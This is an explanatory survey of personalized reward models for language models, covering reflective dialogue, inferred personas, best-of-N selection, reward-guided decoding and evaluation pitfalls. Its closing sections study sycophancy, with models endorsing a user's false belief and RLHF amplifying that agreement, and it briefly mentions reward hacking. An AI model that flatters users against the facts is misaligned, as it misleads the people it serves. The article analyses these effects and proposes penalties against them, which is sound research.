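A language model can ask Ruth why she chose a response instead of guessing. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through dialogue. The user defines a value, such as respect, and explains whether a few varied examples of behavior meet it. The model then suggests which features the user seems to care about and which others they might consider. The user replies and can revise their definition, and the system then asks about the example it finds hardest to judge. A language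 model is given the complete dialogue in its prompt and decides whether new behavior fits the user's definition.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farmer behaved respectfully while picking apples near others' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers compared the system with a version that collected explanations of examples but had no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on each person's labels alone.

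| | Respectful farming | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without it | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a personal neural network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Approximate time for 30 labels | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

The times for 30 labels are estimates based on how long people took to label 50 scenarios. For farming, where people defined respect in very different ways, the dialogue took twice as long as the labels but gave a better model. In the car study, the labels were quicker and more accurate. Each label there was a choice between two outcomes, much like a pairwise comparison. The network's input was also a convenient summary of each scenario in 26 numbers, which a chatbot's answers don't come with. The dialogue system also used GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards.

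An explanation can reveal far more than a choice. Ruth might say she wants short answers only when reading on her phone, which could take dozens of comparisons to learn. But people don't always act on the reasons they give. One participant in the car study admitted deciding several difficult cases by "vibes", and most of Wu's participants didn't notice when they were asked to explain a choice they hadn't made.

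The dialogue may also change people's preferences. Several participants revised their idea of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. Participants labeled the test scenarios only after the dialogue, so the study can't show whether the system discovered their values or helped to form them. Blair and colleagues consider this kind of reflection a benefit, which is reasonable for moral questions that people haven't thought about before, but it is less useful for finding out whether Ruth likes bullet points.

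Stated and inferred preferences can also complement each other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this on a sample of PRISM. A language model predicted 62.4% of choices without user information, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the participant's written instructions for AI systems. It predicted 66.2% when given the persona, the instructions and the participant's ratings of what matters to them.

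### Text or numerical weights

| | Numerical weights | Preferences inferred as text | Reflective dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | About 5 to 20 in PReF's tests | 3 for P-GenRM, 8 or 9 for FSPO | 4 to 6 examples, with explanations |
| Cost per prediction | A few multiplications once the base rewards are known | A long prompt, and often a written analysis | A prompt containing the whole dialogue |
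| Readability | Low, unless the base reward functions have clear meanings | High | High |
| Correction by the user | More comparisons | Editing the text | Replying to the model's suggestions |

The text methods seem to need fewer answers than PReF or LoRe, but no study here compared them on the same people. The number of answers needed also depends on how much the model had already learned. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. It is hard to see how a third choice could reveal enough to raise accuracy by eight points. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of choices, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

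Text methods need more computation when a product has many users. An engineer can compute the base rewards of a response once and use them for everyone, whereas a text method has to process the response again with each person's history. Extra analyses add relatively little time because they share the work of processing the prompt. P-GenRM took 14 minutes on the Chatbot Arena test with one analysis per prediction and 23 minutes with 24.

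Ruth can read a persona and object to it, which she can't easily do with a list of weights. But in SynthesizeMe's results, most of the improvement came from the example comparisons, so deleting a wrong sentence from the persona might barely change the predictions while the examples behind it stay in the prompt. An editing tool should let her remove both the sentence and those examples. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were more favorable toward systems that ask for their preferences than toward those that infer them from demographics or chat history.

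#### The risk of a stereotype

A wrong persona can misrepresent someone's whole character rather than just make some predictions worse, as a wrong weight does. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked annotators to check facts that a language model had inferred about users from their conversations. The share of doubtful or wrong facts was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Over-generalization accounted for 54% of the doubtful cases, such as inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, the model mistook the content of a task for facts about the user, such as crediting a user with five years in marketing because of a fictional cover letter.

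The researchers fixed many of these errors by training a small model to flag unsupported claims and having the original model revise them. In a test on 250 claims, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. However, the annotators weren't the users, so they could judge only whether a claim fitted the conversation.

A persona can also be accurate but generic. Ryan and colleagues had a language model judge whether personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from AI. The best personas matched the person they described 56% of the time and a random person about 46% of the time, so most of their content would have suited many other people.

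Training on synthetic users could make this worse. Singh and colleagues illustrate diverse viewpoints by suggesting a video for a young person learning to cook and a recipe book for an older one. A model trained on such data might infer Ruth's age from one choice and then her other tastes from her age. Singh and colleagues reply that the randomly chosen details in their user descriptions can produce combinations that don't fit any stereotype. This should help, but it doesn't remove the stereotypes already in the data.

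When P-GenRM based its scores only on similar users, it predicted 57.7% of choices on PRISM, below the 63.3% of a pooled reward model. An engineer can run a similar check on any persona, for example by predicting Ruth's held-out choices with somebody else's persona instead of hers. If the accuracy hardly changes, Ruth's persona isn't describing her.

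## Using a personal reward and testing the result

A reward model only scores answers, so to give Ruth a better one, an engineer has to use the scores to change what a language model writes. This step can fail even if the scores predict her choices well.

### Turning scores into answers

#### Choosing the best of several responses

In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Suppose it writes four answers about sleep. Ruth's weights are 1 for brevity and −1 for warmth, and Omar's are −1 for brevity and 2 for warmth.

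| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ruth's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, matter-of-fact | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| One sentence, sympathetic | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full plan, matter-of-fact | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Full plan, sympathetic | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Ruth gets the first answer and Omar gets the last, both from the same language model. Generating four answers takes about four times the computation of generating one, plus the scoring. The model can write all four in parallel, so the wait needn't be four times as long, but the user can't start reading until all four are finished. If all four answers are long, Ruth gets a long answer.

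Each extra candidate response helps less than the one before. If the true rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 30 is 2.04 above. A real reward model won't always pick the best response. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the average gain is multiplied by the correlation between the estimated and true rewards. With a correlation of 0.37, choosing from four responses gains only 0.38 standard deviations.

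In their experiments, a language model imitated how particular people write headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts. They measured success by word overlap with what the person had written. For paper titles, a pooled reward model chose no better than a random pick, and its scores were negatively correlated with quality on 46% of prompts. The paper calls this "reward hacking", but scores unrelated to quality would also give a negative correlation about half the time. For product reviews, models trained on one person each did worse than the pooled model, even though their average correlation was slightly higher (0.43 against 0.40). For a quarter of the reviewers, the personal model gave nearly the same score to everything.

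Zhang and He fixed much of this by having each personal model predict an uncertainty with each score. Examples with high predicted uncertainty then change the model less during training. With 30 candidates, this closed 51–84% of the gap between a random pick and the best possible one. On three of the five tasks, five to ten candidates were enough to beat a language model fine-tuned on the person's own writing. This is good evidence that a personal reward can improve text, but the conditions were favorable. The experiments used only the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories, and the reward models learned from overlap scores, which carry more information than pairwise comparisons.

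#### Guiding each token

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Reward-guided decoding* adds the reward to this process. At each step, the software takes the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest

log(probability of the token) + λ × r(answer so far, including the token)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the model is about to begin Ruth's answer with "Many", as in "Many people struggle with sleep", at a probability of 50%, or with "Keep", as in "Keep a regular bedtime", at 40%. If the rewards are −0.3 and 0.2 and λ is 1, the totals are −0.99 and −0.72, so the answer begins with "Keep".

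The software writes only one answer, but it has to score many partial answers. With ten candidates for each of 300 tokens, it needs up to 3,000 scores, compared with four for best-of-four. The reward model also has to score partial answers even though people compared only finished ones.

#### Training a model for each person

An engineer can instead train the language model to increase Ruth's reward. Answering her then takes no longer than answering anyone else, but someone has to run the training, store the changed parameters and repeat the training as she makes more comparisons. Rezk and colleagues consider this infeasible for many users.

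It takes less compute to train one language model for each base reward function and combine these models according to a user's weights. Bose and colleagues point out that LoRe's reward functions suit this approach. With ten base reward functions, ten language models would be enough for all users.

### What to test, and in what order

The evidence that a personal reward works comes from four kinds of test, listed here from the cheapest to the most convincing:

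1. Measure held-out accuracy, first for people whose comparisons helped to train the shared parts of the model and then for new people.
2. Measure a pooled reward model's accuracy on the same comparisons.
3. Use the reward to produce new answers, and check their quality with a measure that played no part in producing them.
4. Ask the people who made the original comparisons to judge the new answers.

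The split between known and new users matters because a method can do well on one group and badly on the other. With moderately diverse simulated users, Bose and colleagues found that VPL predicted 93.9% of known users' choices and 84.1% of new users' choices. The pooled model predicted 87.8% and 87.2%, respectively. Someone who tested only known users would have chosen VPL, even though the pooled model was better for new users.

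Researchers also have to keep related comparisons on the same side of the split. If Ruth scored four responses to one prompt, all six pairs belong together, because some can be deduced from the others.

To find out whether a model has learned anything about Ruth in particular, one has to compare its accuracy with that of a pooled model that uses the same underlying network and training data. Beating chance isn't enough, because people agree about a lot. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models predict personal preferences, models that knew nothing about the user still did better than 50%. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% in every domain. As with a persona, it also helps to try predicting Ruth's choices with somebody else's weights.

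#### How many test answers are enough

If a model predicts each of Ruth's choices correctly with probability p, the standard error of its accuracy on n test comparisons is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 15 test comparisons and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so a score of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. If a personal model gets 12 right and a pooled model gets 11, the difference is too small to show that the personal model is better.

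The average accuracy over many people is far more precise. With 200 people and 15 comparisons each, its standard error is about 1 point, even if the model's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. An engineer can also estimate that variation. If the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance alone would produce 10.3, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(15² − 10.3²), or 11 points. But 15 answers per person are too few to identify which people the model works badly for.

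### Rezk and colleagues' tests

Rezk and colleagues give the most thorough criticism of personal reward models. They followed several methods from the first kind of test to the third, using the Reddit summaries, PRISM, and a new dataset called Pref-LaMP.

Pref-LaMP consists of researchers' abstracts and titles. The "chosen" response to an abstract is the author's own title, and the "rejected" one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. Pref-LaMP has about 49 such pairs for each of 485 training users and 126 new users. Because it includes each author's own title, Rezk and colleagues could compare generated titles with the real ones.

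The evaluation covered LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, a separate small network for each person, and a personalized version of DPO. It compared these with pooled reward models and in-context learning from a person's earlier choices. It used reward-guided decoding to generate text from a reward model.

They also introduced *policy accuracy*, a test that falls between predicting preferences and generating text. The software adds up the guided score over every token in each of two existing responses and checks whether the one the person chose has the higher total. This shows whether the language model and reward combined still rank that response higher, without generating any text.

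The table gives results for new users. The language models had 1.7 billion parameters for the summaries and 7 billion for the other two datasets. Word overlap is ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words a generated title shares with the author's own.

| Method | Summaries: reward accuracy | Summaries: policy accuracy | PRISM: reward accuracy | PRISM: policy accuracy | Titles: reward accuracy | Titles: word overlap |
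|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% | 77.9% | 64.5% | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.0% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 68.4% | 63.8% | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| PAL | 87.0% | – | 70.7% | – | 53.8% | – |
| Separate network per person | 76.8% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 58.0% | 65.3% | 45.6 |
| No reward | – | 64.6% | – | – | – | 45.5 |

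#### Summaries: a clear success for LoRe

On the summaries, LoRe predicted new workers' choices about nine points better than the pooled model did, and its policy accuracy was 16 points higher than that of the language model without a reward. PAL predicted even more choices correctly, but the researchers couldn't use it for guided decoding. The data covered a single task and included 100 comparisons per new worker, which is about as favorable as real data gets.

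The other personal methods made the language model worse at telling the chosen summary from the rejected one. Separate networks predicted 76.8% of choices, but a language model guided by them scored 55.1%, down from 64.6% without guidance.

Rezk and colleagues measure the link between the two kinds of accuracy with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the summaries, it was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. At 0.08, the two measures put 54% of pairs in the same order, so reward accuracy was hardly better than chance for choosing a method. On PRISM, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Only eight methods had both scores on the summaries, though, so the true correlation there could be much higher or lower.

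#### PRISM: no personal method beat the pooled model

On PRISM, the pooled model predicted 77.9% of choices, and the personal methods predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%. Policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used a subset with one comparison from each of 139 new users. The sample is small enough to make these figures imprecise, and the gap between the pooled model and PReF is five comparisons.

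On the full test set, the pooled model's accuracy was 64.5% and the personal methods' accuracies ranged from 49.1% to 62.7%. The pooled model still did better than the personal ones, but 64.5% is a better estimate of what a pooled model can do on PRISM. *PEBS* (2026), a study of differences in how raters use scales, supports this estimate with a 7-billion-parameter pooled model that correctly predicted 64.0% of 5,402 choices by people it hadn't trained on. The lower estimate also removes one reason to doubt Bose and colleagues' results, because the 61.0% they reported for their pooled model on PRISM no longer looks unusually low.

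#### Titles: different accuracy, similar text

The contrast between reward accuracy and output quality is sharpest for the generated titles. LoRe's reward accuracy was 19 points below the pooled model's, but the two models' titles overlapped equally well with the real ones. PReF's accuracy on the comparisons was close to chance, yet its titles were almost as good. A second version of LoRe equaled the pooled model's accuracy, but its titles averaged only 41.1 because the results varied so much between training runs.

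Rezk and colleagues suggest that guided decoding is sensitive to outliers. A reward can favor the right response on average and still give one token a bad score that makes the rest of the answer worse. How they chose λ may also explain part of the similarity. They picked the value that best balanced word overlap, fluency and policy accuracy. If a reward model is useless, this procedure can give it so little weight that the language model writes much as it would without guidance, and indeed most guided results were within half a point of the unguided 45.5.

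In-context learning did change the text. The best version retrieved the person's most relevant earlier examples for each new abstract.

| Size of language model | No reward or examples | Best reward-guided result | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

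The smallest model gained nothing from the retrieved examples, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored about three points higher with them than with the best reward model. At that size, randomly chosen examples from the same author also beat every reward model, with a score of 47.4. Rezk and colleagues advise practitioners to use retrieved examples instead of the published personal reward methods.

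#### How far the criticism reaches

These experiments tested only one way of using a reward, guided decoding, in which the reward model scores partial answers. This is hard for a model trained on complete answers. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it scores only complete answers. Rezk and colleagues left it out because they thought it was too slow. Zhang and He later got useful gains from it with a suitable reward model.

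The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters for the language models and half a billion for the reward models, far below what current products use. In-context learning improved with size, so larger language models might widen its lead, but a larger reward model might also give better guidance.

Word overlap with an author's own title is a narrow measure of taste. An author might have preferred a generated title to the one they published, particularly if coauthors or a journal influenced it. The measure may also favor in-context learning, because researchers return to the same subjects and a title retrieved from an earlier paper is likely to share words with the new one. None of the comparisons used another author's examples, which would have shown how much of the gain was personal. By contrast, people in Kirk and colleagues' blind test preferred fine-tuned models to prompted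 ones, but those prompts didn't contain a selection of past choices.

The reward accuracies for titles have a weakness too. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often identify it by its poor fit with the abstract, without any information about the author. This probably explains why the pooled model did so well.

#### The dispute over LoRe

Rezk and colleagues say that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published results on PRISM. They attribute this to problems in how Bose and colleagues prepared the data, and cite a report on the code's public page. If they are right, LoRe's ten-point gain over a pooled model may not be real. In Cai and colleagues' test, LoRe was about one point behind the pooled model, which also casts doubt on the gain. Bose and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

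Rezk and colleagues didn't test LoRe quite as published. They trained a small reward model from scratch instead of building on a strong existing one, and dropped a penalty that keeps LoRe close to the existing model. They also had to change PReF so that it could score a single response, and they ran it on PRISM's original data, which lacks the overlap between users that PReF needs. The results therefore show how these methods perform with small models and sparse data, not at their best. The doubt about LoRe's PRISM figure doesn't depend on these changes, and it doesn't affect the results on summaries, where both teams found a gain.

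### When a reward model judges its own answers

Suppose an engineer uses Ruth's reward model to choose the best of four answers, then reports how often the model scores the chosen answer above an ordinary one. This evaluation is circular because the engineer chose the answer for its high score.

Even random scores would pass this test. If five responses get random scores, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the first four beats the fifth 80% of the time. The best of 99 would beat one more response 99% of the time. Rezk and colleagues saw this in practice when they used each method's reward model to compare that method's output with unguided text. Some methods won 99% of the time, but their output did not overlap more with the authors' real titles than the unguided text did.

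Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. This avoids the circularity only if the judge knows what the person wants, and the evidence for that is poor. In their study of facts inferred about users, Zhang and colleagues asked their three annotators, who weren't the users, to rate personalized responses against ordinary ones. The annotators' ratings averaged 3.18 and Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 4.02. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38.

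Bose and colleagues explain that researchers rely on substitutes for people's judgments because the people in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge new answers. A separate reward model, trained on comparisons not used to generate the answers, partly addresses this problem. It can expose errors specific to the first model, but not errors that both models learned from the same kind of data.

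### Asking the same people

The best test is to show people new answers and ask which they prefer. PReF's study with volunteers did this, but it didn't compare the personal answers with ones chosen using a pooled model or a stranger's weights. A fuller test would include both, choose all the answers from the same set of candidates, and show them in random order. If people prefer the personal answers to the pooled ones 55% of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons for that result to be two standard errors above 50%, and more if a few people supply most of the comparisons.

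*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows why testing the result is worthwhile. Its 87 participants compared answers written with and without information about their lives, and overall they didn't prefer the personal ones. For each question, the model received nine pieces of information from the participant's own ChatGPT history and recent events. There were three versions of the instructions for using this information: only when it would meaningfully improve the answer, when relevant, or whenever possible.

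| | Preferred the answer with personal information | Preferred the answer without it | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it when relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the instructions encouraged personalization, the less people liked it. With the middle instruction, preferences varied by model. People preferred the personal answers from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without personal information (59.5% to 30.7%).

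The researchers had picked the 15 of each person's 100 questions where the information made the largest difference, so these percentages don't describe everyday use, where the information would often change little. The study also tested facts about people's lives, whereas a reward learned from Ruth's choices might only make her answers shorter. But the result does show that an answer that draws on knowledge about a person isn't necessarily better for them.

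Automatic judges chose the personal answer more often than people did. On comparisons where people had a strong preference, people chose it 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 and 81.1% for an existing reward model that could see the personal information. Neither judge predicted people's choices much better than always picking the answer without personal information, which would have matched those choices 55.0% of the time.

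A reward model trained on these people's choices did better and was right 72.8% of the time. It gave higher scores to answers that used relevant personal information and lower scores to those that made unwarranted assumptions about the user, though the number of headings and the relative length of the answers had the largest weights. On the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. An engineer could personalize answers only when the model is confident enough, and give people the ordinary answer otherwise.

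### When approval is the wrong target

All these tests treat the person's choice as the right answer. That is reasonable for a preference such as brevity, but a person may also prefer an answer that is false. If Omar wrongly believes that whisky at bedtime improves his sleep, he may prefer an answer that agrees with him, and a reward model that predicts his choices well will learn to favor such answers.

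Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgment don't support it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that the boundary between sycophancy and personalization is unclear, partly because the same comparison can record both. If Omar picks a warm answer that endorses the whisky over a cold one that corrects him, the engineer can't tell whether he was responding to the warmth or the endorsement.

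Language models tend to agree with users even without a personal reward. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on seven families of models in which a user simply stating an opinion led the models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

#### How optimization amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward increases sycophancy. Standard training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. If agreeing answers have higher rewards on average than correcting ones, training with a small β makes agreement more common.

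Suppose 10% of the original model's answers endorse the whisky and Omar's reward scores each of them 1 point above any correction. With β equal to 1, the share of endorsements rises to

0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 23%

With β equal to 3, the chance of endorsing the whisky rises to 69%. Best-of-N has a similar effect, because the chosen answer endorses the whisky whenever at least one of the N answers does. This happens 34% of the time with four answers and 81% with 16. If the original model never endorsed the whisky, neither method could make it do so, so a model that is highly confident in the facts is partly protected.

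A pooled reward gives some protection against one person's mistake, because other people's choices may favor the correction. A personal reward gives Omar's own choices more influence, so his mistake can reinforce itself. Once the system mostly shows him answers that agree with him, his next comparisons will be between two such answers, and he will have no chance to show that he would have accepted a well-explained correction.

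#### Evidence from personalized models

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how information about a user affects a model's agreement with that user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user, and noted whether agreement would be appropriate. Fourteen models answered the same messages with and without information about the user. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of a sample.

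Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation raised it too, even when it was with a different invented person. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. So some of the effect seems to come from personal conversation in general, not only from what the models knew about this user. The messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so 7 points isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The study put profiles in the prompt rather than training personal reward models.

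Bhattacharjee and colleagues did examine the comparisons such models learn from. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The two responses were equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset collected in five countries to study diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The researchers conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

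That is mostly reassuring, but when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as users do when they provide data for a personal reward. An average over all users can't show how strongly any one of them prefers agreement, and a personal reward would learn a stronger preference for agreement from a user who has one.

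#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. They derive the smallest change to the trained model that keeps such endorsements from becoming more common than they were before training. In the whisky example, the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the share of endorsements to 10%. Among answers that correct Omar, the ones he likes best still get the highest reward, so he can be corrected in a warm tone and with a detailed plan.

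The penalty doesn't bring endorsements below the original 10%, so it can't repair a model that was already sycophantic. The software also has to detect that the belief is false, which is feasible for whisky and sleep but much harder for a quarrel with a colleague, where it has only one side's account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest acting earlier, by checking whether the training comparisons reward agreement in cases that call for correction, and rebalancing them if they do. A dozen comparisons from one person leave little to rebalance. For a new user, it is safer to let the personal weights control only length, tone and layout, and to use the same reward for everyone on questions of fact.
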